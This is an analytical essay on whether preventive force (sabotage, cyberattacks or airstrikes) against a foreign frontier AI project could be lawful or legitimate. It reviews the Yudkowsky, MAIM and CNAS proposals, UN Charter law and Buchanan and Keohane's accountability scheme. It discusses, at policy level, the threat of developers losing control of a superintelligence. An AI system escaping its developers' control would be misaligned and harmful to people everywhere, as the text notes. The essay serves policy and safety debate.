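# When Could Preventive Force Against a Foreign AI Project Be Legitimate?

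## What has been proposed, and what "legitimate" means here

Preventive force is the use of force against a feared harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. Governments and scholars have argued about it for decades, mostly over nuclear weapons. Since 2023, some strategists and writers on AI safety have proposed that states be ready to sabotage or bomb a foreign AI project that they believe could cause a catastrophe.

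The proposals concern frontier AI projects, which are efforts to build AI systems at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. Some frontier developers hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to dominate all other governments. Alternatively, developers might lose control of a superintelligence, which could then harm people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building it.

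Sabotage and bombing are conceivable only because frontier AI depends on physical infrastructure. Developers need compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it, and they keep very large numbers of those chips in data centres.

### The range of acts

Preventive force is one kind of preventive coercion, which also includes sabotage short of war and threats of either. For AI, the acts under discussion range from covertly degrading a training run, to an overt cyberattack, to a kinetic strike on a data centre.

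A training run is the long computation by which developers produce a model. A foreign state could secretly degrade one so that it fails or yields a weaker model than the developers expected, and they might never learn that anyone had interfered. An overt cyberattack also does its damage through computer networks, but the victims know they have been attacked, and the attacker may want them to know who did it. A kinetic strike destroys the target physically, for example with missiles or bombs, and can kill people inside. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so as part of an ongoing conflict with the United States, so the attack is a poor precedent for preventive force.

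Some measures that slow a rival or help a government catch up with it don't count as preventive force, even though people object to them, because they don't disable anything. A government that bars its companies from selling advanced chips abroad is withholding goods, and one that steals a rival's designs leaves the rival's project running.

The proposed acts range from covert degradation to missile strikes, and those likely to do more harm are also harder to hide, which makes the acts awkward to judge. Covertly degrading a project may injure nobody, but legislators and foreign governments cannot question a decision they never hear about. A missile strike is far more destructive, and no government could keep it secret.

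### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known early proposal in a TIME article in March 2023. Several thousand people had just signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die.

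He therefore called for governments to shut down the large computing clusters, to cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap over time. He allowed no exception for governments or their militaries. States would make agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and they would track chip sales. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, he wrote, the states inside it should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He accepted that this carried some risk of nuclear war. He later wrote that he had meant conventional strikes, not the first use of nuclear weapons.

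People who quote Yudkowsky on airstrikes often leave out the rest of his proposal, in which states use force to back a general rule that they have already bound themselves to follow. He did not single out China or any other country, and he rejected talk of an arms race. Researchers at his institute have since drafted an international agreement on similar lines. His scheme still raises the hard question of whether force is legitimate against a state that never agreed to the rule.

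### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The paper combines MAIM with keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a state's own economy and military. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

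The argument starts with a state watching a rival race towards superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the system, it may gain a monopoly on strategic power and be able to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the watching state is still in danger. Either way, the watching state has reason to fear for its survival, and so a motive to stop the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that it also has the means, because an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by kinetic strikes on data centres. States that foresee this will not bid for such a monopoly. The resulting deterrence could be stable, much as fear of retaliation has kept nuclear powers from attacking one another.

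MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, under which a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens preventive action in response to what a rival is building, before anyone has attacked. Critics who doubt that the threat would work, or who expect it to escalate, often start from this difference.

The two fears also differ morally. Domination would depend on later choices by the rival's leaders, who might choose otherwise, while loss of control would be an accident that no one involved wanted. A state that cites both fears to justify a strike is making two separate cases, each with its own evidence.

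Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a description of an existing dynamic, not as advocacy of attacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a commentary that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy republished, likewise restates it as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. A forecast needs no moral defence, since one can correctly predict an unjustified war. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend steps to maintain the dynamic, including clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what goes on inside them. A government that took this advice would be adopting a policy of deterrence, which depends on rivals believing that someone would carry out the threat. It would therefore have to decide whether it was entitled to carry out the threat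 if deterrence failed.

The argument applies to any side. A government that feared an American monopoly would have the same motive to attack American projects, and it might think even some risk of nuclear war was justified.

### The CNAS report and what became of it

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a mainstream Washington think tank, took up the question in *Superpowers and AGI*. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, was a White House official under President Obama and is now deputy head of research on Indo-Pacific security at CNAS. Much of the public knows the paper only as a call to bomb China.

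Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would then compete. Of his nine recommendations, the relevant one here is that Washington conduct a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, better ways to track progress towards AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS's summary of the recommendations does not mention a strike.

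A government can run an exercise without attacking anyone, and a government that had never thought the matter through would be more likely to blunder. The wording is still open to criticism, because an exercise on when and how to intervene leaves out whether to intervene at all. Stokes's exercise also concerns stopping one rival from having AGI, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to stop everyone from building a system that he thought would kill everyone. A state that wants to keep its lead has a weaker claim to use force than one that wants to prevent a disaster, and a government might be tempted to say it is preventing a disaster when its aim is to keep its lead.

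Stokes does discuss force in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In a passage that appears in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes ranks kinetic attacks last, as the "most dangerous" option with the most risk of escalation. He adds that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

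Some of his own analysis weakens the case for acting. CNAS states that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, since the state would still have to apply it to useful tasks at an acceptable cost. AGI's arrival might also be gradual and impossible to observe. If so, the fear of domination is less compelling than MAIM's proponents suppose, and a government waiting for the moment to strike might not recognise it.

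Stokes went further when speaking at an online event on 3 September, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which drew on earlier press reports. He said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI and begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. It is unclear from his remarks whether he wanted them to set a standard of proof before a crisis or to build a case for a decision that officials already favour.

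As the coverage spread, it described the proposal in stronger terms. Wilkins reports what a laggard state "could" do, while TechRadar has Stokes saying that the United States "should" do it. Both outlets also write that he treats AGI as inevitable, although he disclaims any judgment on whether or when it will emerge. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incidents monitor, describes CNAS as "suggesting military strikes". Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial response in a Chinese state-run newspaper, likens talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also treats a remark by Stokes about reasoning from the science to its policy implications as an admission that the aim was always to influence policy. CNAS's own newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), introduced the report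 on 2 September without mentioning force.

Stokes discussed bombing as an option, called it the most dangerous one, and recommended that officials rehearse the decision, but he did not recommend bombing. Neither the headlines nor the newsletter describes his position fairly.

### Prevention and preemption

Global Times also accuses CNAS of floating a "preemptive strike". The word "preemptive" is common in this debate and usually wrong. In an article on the range of opinion about AGI, CNAS (2025) itself lists a policy of "military preemption" to ensure that no one can build it.

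Preemptive force is used against an imminent attack, such as when the enemy's aircraft are fuelled and its orders have gone out. Preventive force is used against a more distant danger, which may never arrive. Many people who accept preemption reject prevention, because a state that waits until an attack is imminent has much better evidence that the attack is real and fewer alternatives to force. Calling a preventive strike preemptive wrongly implies that it has the same justification.

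Every strike that Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and his co-authors, or Stokes discusses is preventive on these definitions. A rival that trains a powerful model has not attacked anyone, and it is not about to attack merely because training is nearly complete. The definitions fit badly if developers are hours from losing control of a superintelligence, because the harm would be imminent but there would be no attack and no attacker. The distinction was developed for armies, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far it applies to accidents.

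### Justified, lawful, legitimate

People often confuse three judgments about a use of force. An act is justified if the moral reasons for it are good enough, given the alternatives and the people it will harm. It is lawful if the applicable rules permit it, and for force between states those rules are international law, above all the Charter of the United Nations. Legitimacy is an agent's or institution's right to make and carry out a decision, which is a separate question from whether the decision is correct or lawful.

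The three do not always go together. A citizen who locks a murderer in his cellar had no right to try the case, even if he has the right man and chose the sentence a court would have given. A properly constituted court that convicts an innocent person in good faith has made a mistake, but it was entitled to decide. Not everyone uses "legitimate" this way, however. The independent commission that examined NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo called the campaign illegal but legitimate, by which it meant morally justified.

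The narrower sense matters for AI because experts disagree about whether superintelligence is near and whether its builders could control it. When a danger is not plain enough for observers to check a government's judgment against what they see, much depends on who makes that judgment, who can challenge it, and what happens to those who made it if they are wrong. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 2004 that preventive force can be justified only within institutions that hold its users to account. On their view, a state acting alone cannot justify force just by being right about the threat, because accountability is part of the justification.

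Philosophers usually assess war by an older set of criteria. Most of these criteria govern the decision to use force, and the last governs how to fight.

- Just cause: the state is responding to a wrong or a threat grave enough to warrant force.
- Legitimate authority: the decision comes from a body with the standing to take a political community to war.
- Right intention: the state acts for the sake of the just cause and not for some other gain.
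- Necessity, or last resort: no less harmful means would avert the threat well enough.
- Reasonable prospect of success: the force has a real chance of achieving its aim.
- Proportionality: the harm caused is not excessive relative to the harm averted.
- Discrimination: those who fight direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians.

Necessity and proportionality apply to each attack within a war as well as to the war itself. On the traditional reading, any sovereign government meets the criterion of legitimate authority, even if it doesn't explain itself to outsiders or answer to anyone afterwards. Buchanan and Keohane think this standard is far too weak when the harm is still only feared.

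### State A and State B

Suppose State A and State B are at peace. A's intelligence services suspect that a frontier AI project in B will build a superintelligent system within a year and that its developers will then lose control of the system. B has not threatened A. The developers mean no harm and believe they can keep the system under control. A's government considers a missile strike on the data centre where the project trains its models, knowing that engineers are working inside.

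A fears an accident, so it cannot say that B is planning to attack it. A year is long enough to try diplomacy and for the intelligence to change. Doing nothing could lead to losses in every country if A is right. But A could also be wrong, in which case a strike would kill people over a disaster that was never going to happen, and might start a war. A's government would also find it hard to prove afterwards that it had been right, because nobody can observe what the project would have become once the data centre is destroyed.

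## What international law already permits and forbids

State A's lawyers would first have to classify the act, because international law distinguishes among a missile strike, a cyberattack that wrecks equipment, and a covert operation that only spoils a training run. An argument that excuses the covert operation may not excuse the other two.

### The ban on force and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A missile strike by A on a data centre in B would be a use of force regardless of who owned the building or how good A's motives were. A few lawyers have argued that the ban doesn't cover a brief raid that neither takes territory nor overthrows a government. Most disagree, partly because the article also bans force that is inconsistent with the UN's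 purposes in any other way.

The UN Charter's ban on force also covers threats. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. This poses a legal problem for MAIM, because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes potential kinetic strikes on data centres among the acts that deter a bid for dominance. A government that threatened to bomb a rival's data centres once training passed some point would violate the Charter by making the threat, unless the strike itself would be lawful.

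The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two exceptions. The first is self-defence. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must report its actions to the Council immediately, so it could not comply and also keep its part secret.

The other exception is force that the UN Security Council authorises. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade or communications. If it considers those inadequate, it can take military action under Article 42.

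### How far ahead self-defence can reach

A has not suffered an attack, so it would have to argue that it may act before one happens. Lawyers usually begin with the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers used to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837, Canadian militiamen crossed the border and set the boat on fire. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

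Webster's words became the standard test for preemptive force. *The Merits of the Case*, a book chapter on who was right in the dispute, quotes one historian's view that the raid itself hardly met that test. Lawyers disagree about whether the right to act before an attack survived the Charter. Some lawyers read Article 51 strictly, so that the attack must have begun. Others point out that the article preserves an "inherent" right of self-defence, which they take to be the older right with Webster's limits. A fails on both readings because it has a year to deliberate and try other means.

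The US government tried to loosen the imminence test in its 2002 National Security Strategy. Its chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* notes that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. The administration argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, so it wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It claimed a right to act even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain, and argued that the case for acting grows with the size of the threat. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* describes this as an enlargement of the classic doctrine.

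If imminence is expanded to cover distant but enormous harms, it no longer restrains anyone. A government can always describe a distant harm as enormous, and this is easy to do with superintelligence. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its legal case relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions rather than on this expanded doctrine.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more careful version in 2012. He was writing about attacks by non-state groups such as terrorists. His principles make imminence depend on several factors:

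- how immediate the threat is;
- how probable an attack is;
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- how much harm it would do;
- whether the state is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

The British and Australian governments endorsed these factors in 2017. Critics objected that Bethlehem had presented the legal opinions of powerful states as if every state shared them, when states were divided.

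A could cite the last two factors, since the feared harm is vast and a finished superintelligence might be impossible to stop. But Bethlehem and the Bush administration relaxed only the requirement for how imminent an attack must be. They still assumed an enemy who intended to attack, and B's developers intend no harm.

UN bodies have been less willing to interpret the rule broadly. In Resolution 487 of 1981, the Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had justified as self-defence. A panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 accepted force against an imminent attack but concluded that a state with good evidence of a more distant danger should take that evidence to the Council.

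Repeated breaches by powerful states can weaken the ban on force. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critique of the 2026 American attack on Iran, describes a pattern of US policy that treats the ban as optional. But governments that use force still nearly always claim an exception to the ban, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, that a state which defends its conduct this way confirms the rule.

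### Whether training a system could be an armed attack

Some opponents of superintelligence believe that the right of self-defence already covers preventive force against a foreign AI project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". The draft would authorise sabotaging systems by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force, and lists an appeal to the Security Council as an available step.

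The draft cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for states protecting themselves, and mentions the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Neither helps much, because Chapter VII gives the Security Council, not individual states, the power to act against threats, and the strikes show only that states use force in this way. A treaty could let its members consent in advance to action against one another, but it could not remove the Charter rights of a state that has not joined.

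In the Nicaragua case, the court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, and training a model involves no force at all. The court also held that a state may arm itself as heavily as it likes unless it has accepted a limit. If building missiles is not an armed attack, it is hard to see how training a model could be. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) criticises the Charter for regulating peacetime military preparations poorly and advocates principles of just preparation for war. This criticism supports writing new rules, but A cannot rely on them until they exist.

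The law is less clear once a system has escaped its developers and is doing damage abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether a use of force must be intentional, so Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (2026) examines both intention and causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) favours objective criteria, because there may be no human intention to find when AI takes part in an operation. The criteria are whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and whether the link between the two was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible.

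If a government project in B released a system that wrecked A's power grid, A could argue on these grounds that B had used force by accident. The argument would not support a strike a year earlier, when there would be no effects to trace. It would also be weaker if the developers were a private company, because a company's conduct is not automatically attributed to the state.

### Whether it could be a threat to the peace

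The UN Security Council can find a threat to international peace and security even when nobody has launched an attack or done anything wrong. In 2014 it made that finding about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which nobody had caused on purpose. It responded by calling for aid, not by authorising force. It has also treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat in general, without waiting for anyone to use them. The Council could therefore find that a badly controlled AI project threatens the peace, even if everyone involved meant well.

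Article 51 is much narrower than Article 39 because a state can invoke it alone, in an emergency, on its own reading of the facts. Other governments can usually see for themselves whether an armed attack has occurred, but a "threat to the peace" is a matter of judgment, which the Charter leaves to the fifteen members of the Security Council. At least nine must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members may vote against.

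China and the United States, the most likely targets, are both permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto action against its own projects. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. The Council could therefore realistically authorise force only against a project in a state that no permanent member wants to protect.

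The Security Council has so far done little more than talk about AI. Britain convened its first meeting on AI's dangers to international peace in July 2023, as UN News reported. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on 31 December 2025. In September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped" and that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. Much of the paper concerns AI in armed conflict, and a finding that training a model threatens the peace would go further than that.

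### Cyber operations short of force

A might prefer to sabotage the training run through computer networks. The usual reference on cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It does not bind states, but governments often consult it. The 2017 second edition treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Severity matters most, and the experts also consider how immediate, direct and measurable the effects are.

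A cyberattack that burned out the data centre's equipment or killed someone inside would therefore be a use of force, just as a bombing would be. Most lawyers would probably put covertly degrading a training run below the threshold because it damages nothing physical, but they could not be certain. France and the Netherlands both stated in 2019 that an operation without physical damage might still count as force. The Dutch government gave very serious economic harm as its example, which could be relevant here because a training run can cost an enormous amount of money.

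An operation below that threshold can still be an unlawful intervention. According to the Nicaragua judgment, a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion over matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Covert sabotage fits this definition badly if coercion means pressuring a government to change its mind, because sabotage can't pressure a government that doesn't know about it. Since 2022, Britain has taken the broader view that an operation can be coercive because it takes away the victim state's control over such a matter. Secretly ruining a national AI project would seem to be coercive under this view.

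Governments also disagree about whether entering another state's networks is unlawful in itself. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that such an intrusion would break. On its view, A would not break the law merely by getting into B's networks, but ruining the project could still be an unlawful intervention. The African Union's common position, adopted in 2024, treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory as an unlawful breach of sovereignty, however slight the harm.

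A's aim might not settle the matter either. If the same data centre also ran hospital systems, and A's operation foreseeably took them down, lawyers following International Law Blog's approach would also judge A by that effect.

### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

International law can excuse an otherwise unlawful act, and two of these excuses are relevant to sabotage. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included both in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

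A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to press another state to stop breaking international law. It must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The state must normally call on the wrongdoer to comply and give notice before it acts. It may skip the notice in urgent cases, and Britain denies that notice is always necessary for covert cyber operations. A state can never use force as a countermeasure. Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN General Assembly annexed to a resolution in 2001, preserves the Charter's ban on force.

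A's main difficulty is that B must already have broken a rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, based on human rights law and the precautionary principle, that states have a duty to regulate AI and cooperate against its dangers. If so, B may be breaching that duty by letting a reckless project continue. But the paper treats human rights tribunals as the place to test such claims, and no international court has yet confirmed the duty.

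Under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, which would be too late for A. A would do better to show that B had breached an earlier duty, such as assessing the risk or warning its neighbours. Any countermeasure would then have to aim at getting B to perform that duty, not simply at making the project fail, and A would have to stop once B complied.

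Necessity does not require wrongdoing by the state hosting the AI project, so it suits a feared accident better than justifications that do. Under Article 25 of the UN's articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that necessity justified abandoning works on the Danube for fear of ecological damage. The court accepted that a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but found the danger too uncertain. A state using force against an AI project would have to show that loss of control was certain, not just likely, and no one can do that at present.

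A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the situation. A government racing to build superintelligence itself, as the great powers in MAIM are, would struggle to deny that it had helped create the danger.

The case most favourable to A is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off the English coast in 1967. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil and limit the damage, and no state protested. The International Law Commission discusses the bombing as an example of necessity. But the spill was already happening, the crew had left, and the ship was not on another state's territory. A data centre in B, with engineers at work inside, differs on all three counts. Most lawyers also deny that necessity can excuse force against another state, because the Charter has its own exceptions and governments have abused the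 plea, as when the German chancellor defended the 1914 invasion of neutral Belgium by declaring that necessity knows no law.

### The legal position of each act

| Act against a foreign AI project | Without Council authorisation | With Council authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips or other goods | Generally lawful, unless a treaty forbids it | Lawful, and the Council can require all members to do it |
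| Threatening a strike | Unlawful if the strike would be | Lawful within the Council's terms |
| Covertly degrading a training run, with no physical damage | Probably not force, but probably unlawful as intervention or a breach of sovereignty. States disagree, and the excuses are narrow | Lawful within the Council's terms, probably under Article 41 |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment or kills | Unlawful force, unless in self-defence against an armed attack or, on the wider view, an imminent one | Lawful within the Council's terms, under Article 42 |
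| Kinetic strike | The same as for a destructive cyberattack | The same, and the attacker must still obey the separate law on targeting |

### What legality settles

A's proposed strike is unlawful without the Security Council's approval, and A's government should not tell legislators otherwise. Breaking the law also counts against the strike's legitimacy. A and nearly every other state agreed to leave decisions about distant threats to the Council, and by striking, A would make for itself a decision that it expects other states to leave to the Council. A's confidence in its own intelligence reports is not enough to justify overriding that agreement.

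China and the United States can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council would refuse to authorise force against a project in either country, whether the evidence of danger was weak or overwhelming. Its refusal therefore would not show that A was wrong about the threat or that a strike would be unjustified.

The Security Council could lawfully authorise a strike on a weak state's project while its permanent members continued more dangerous work at home. Nobody would have to answer to the people the strike harmed, because the Charter does not oblige the Council to publish the evidence, submit its finding to independent review or compensate the victims if the intelligence turns out to be wrong.

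## Buchanan and Keohane's conditions for preventive force

Buchanan and Keohane would require states that use preventive force to show their evidence, submit to independent review and pay if they turn out to be wrong. They set out the scheme in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), which they finished about nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. They had weapons of mass destruction and planned atrocities in mind, not AI.

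### From stopping atrocities to preventing them

Their argument has five steps.

1. Everyone has basic human rights, which matter whatever country a person lives in. A government may give some priority to its own citizens, but it may not ignore what its actions do to foreigners.
2. States may sometimes use force to stop massive violations of these rights that are already under way.
3. If protecting these rights can justify force to stop a massacre, it can in principle justify force to prevent one.
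4. Preventive force is unusually open to error and abuse, because governments often misjudge distant threats and can use them as a cover for other aims.
5. Preventive force is therefore justified only within institutions that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attack, without making it too hard to act when inaction would be disastrous.

Absolute pacifists reject the second step. Buchanan and Keohane don't argue with them, because every rival view they discuss also allows some uses of force. They claim only that preventive force is sometimes permissible, not that states have a duty to use it.

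One objection to the third step is that the target has not yet harmed anyone. Buchanan and Keohane answer by comparing preventive force with the law of conspiracy. If several people agree to commit a murder, the police may arrest them and a court may punish them before they try to kill anyone, though many jurisdictions also require that one of them has taken some step towards the crime, such as buying the weapon. Conspirators have already done wrong by planning the murder together, so the state is not punishing them merely for what it predicts they will do. Likewise, leaders who have agreed on an atrocity and begun preparing it have already done something that may justify force against them.

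The comparison with police arrests is imperfect because police arrest only the suspects, who then face trial, whereas a bomb also kills people who had no part in the plan. The comparison also applies only when someone plans to do wrong. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, a critical study of the scheme, describes the condition as a planned "wrongful act" that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. Engineers who expect their AI system to be safe are not planning such an act, so the comparison does not cover force used to prevent a feared accident.

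A state also cannot always wait for better evidence. Buchanan and Keohane point out that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then they would have had to sacrifice more to avert the threat.

The fifth step is the most distinctive and the easiest to doubt. Someone could agree that preventive force is dangerous and still think that a state may act alone in a dire emergency when no suitable institution exists. But the state would then have to judge for itself whether the emergency was real, and an institution was needed in the first place because states judge such things badly.

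### The four positions they reject

Buchanan and Keohane compare their view with four others.

- **Just War Blanket Prohibition:** states may use force against an attack that is occurring or imminent, but never against a more distant one.
- **Legal Status Quo:** states may use preventive force only if the Security Council authorises it.
- **National Interest:** a state may use preventive force whenever its leaders judge that this would serve the nation's interests.
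- **Expanded Right of Self-Defense:** a state may decide for itself to use force against a threat to it that is not yet imminent. The 2002 US National Security Strategy came close to claiming this right.

The blanket prohibition protects people from mistaken attacks but gives no weight to those who die because nobody acted in time. Buchanan and Keohane cite the philosopher Michael Walzer for the just war view. Kaufman (2005), in *What's Wrong With Preventive War*, argues that neither side has just war doctrine quite right, whether they say preventive war is always wrong because only self-defence is permissible or treat it as a legitimate tool against terrorists.

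Buchanan and Keohane reject the National Interest view at the first step of their argument because it lets leaders disregard the rights of foreigners. The expanded right of self-defence at least requires a threat, but it lets the state that feels threatened judge that threat, with no one to correct it before it acts or penalise it afterwards.

The Legal Status Quo is the closest to Buchanan and Keohane's own view, since it already requires a collective decision. Banta reports that they consider it too strict, because one veto can block a justified action, and too lax, because the states that approve an action are not accountable to anyone for the result.

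### How the scheme would work

Buchanan and Keohane take their notion of accountability from the political scientist Andreas Schedler. An agent is accountable if it must inform others of what it does, justify it to them, and suffer a penalty for misconduct. A government that publishes a dossier before going to war meets at most the first two requirements.

Under the scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force must first make a contract with a diverse body of states. It must present evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance that an impartial body will check afterward whether its claims were accurate and its force proportionate. A state that fails this evaluation faces a penalty, and states that opposed a justified action can face one too.

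A group of close allies may share the same interests and faulty intelligence. A diverse body is more likely to include governments that doubt the evidence or have no stake in the target's defeat. States also argue more carefully when others can turn their arguments against them. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, governments at the World Trade Organization hesitate to defend their trade barriers with legal arguments that other governments could later use.

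Presenting the case beforehand makes bluffing riskier, because a government that exaggerates a threat to the Council leaves a record that investigators can compare with what they find on the ground. Buchanan and Keohane's *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011) reuses these provisions for humanitarian intervention. It also requires discussion of non-military options and lets sceptical states question those that want to intervene.

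Article 51 requires a state that claims self-defence to report to the UN Security Council. But the state reports on itself, no criteria govern the report, and nothing happens if the report is unconvincing. In the 2004 scheme, an impartial body writes the report. It must address the facts and, because nobody can observe a harm that was prevented, also whether the state's reasons for acting were reasonable.

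The penalties should weigh most heavily on governments that privately doubt their own case. Suppose the review would catch any false claim and the penalty is $50 billion. A government that sees a 5% chance it is wrong expects to lose $2.5 billion, while one that sees a 40% chance expects to lose $20 billion. Other states can therefore learn something about how good the evidence is from whether a government is willing to accept the terms. Buchanan and Keohane refer here to George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones distrust even honest sellers, and a seller can overcome the distrust by offering a warranty. A government that sincerely believes weak evidence would still accept the terms, so the penalties are less effective against self-deception than against lying.

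A state that occupied another country after an unjustified attack would keep its legal duties to the population but lose much of its power to make decisions there. This would reduce what an aggressor could hope to gain.

### Making powerful states pay

A strong state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put money in escrow before it acts, so that a third party can release the money once the review is complete. They cite the 1981 agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis, under which Iranian money in a security account paid awards to American claimants. But the United States had already frozen Iran's assets, whereas a great power that wanted to attack would have to hand over its own money voluntarily.

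A state might accept Buchanan and Keohane's conditions to win support from other countries. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the Iraq war, which the Council had not approved. These are only two wars, and the Gulf War also had a much clearer justification because Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

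A permanent member could also try to veto findings against it. To prevent this, the Council could decide beforehand to treat votes on the review body's membership, its report and any penalties as procedural. Procedural decisions need nine votes, and no permanent member can veto them. But the permanent members would have to agree to that arrangement.

### Penalties for those who block action

At present a state can oppose preventive action with few consequences, even if its motive is to protect a client or a trading partner. Buchanan and Keohane would change this by making objectors answer for their claims too. If the review finds that the action was justified, those who acted have performed a public service, and the states that stayed out may have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace. They compare these states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to carry arms but must accept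 comparable burdens, for example by serving as medics.

This part of the scheme treats action and inaction more fairly, but it is easier to apply when the action goes ahead over a state's objections, because investigators can then visit the target country and judge who was right. If the objectors succeed in stopping the action, there may be nothing to inspect unless the disaster happens. The penalties could also silence a small state that had good reason to doubt the evidence but could not afford reconstruction costs if the evidence proved correct. To avoid that, the review would have to excuse objections that were reasonable when the state made them.

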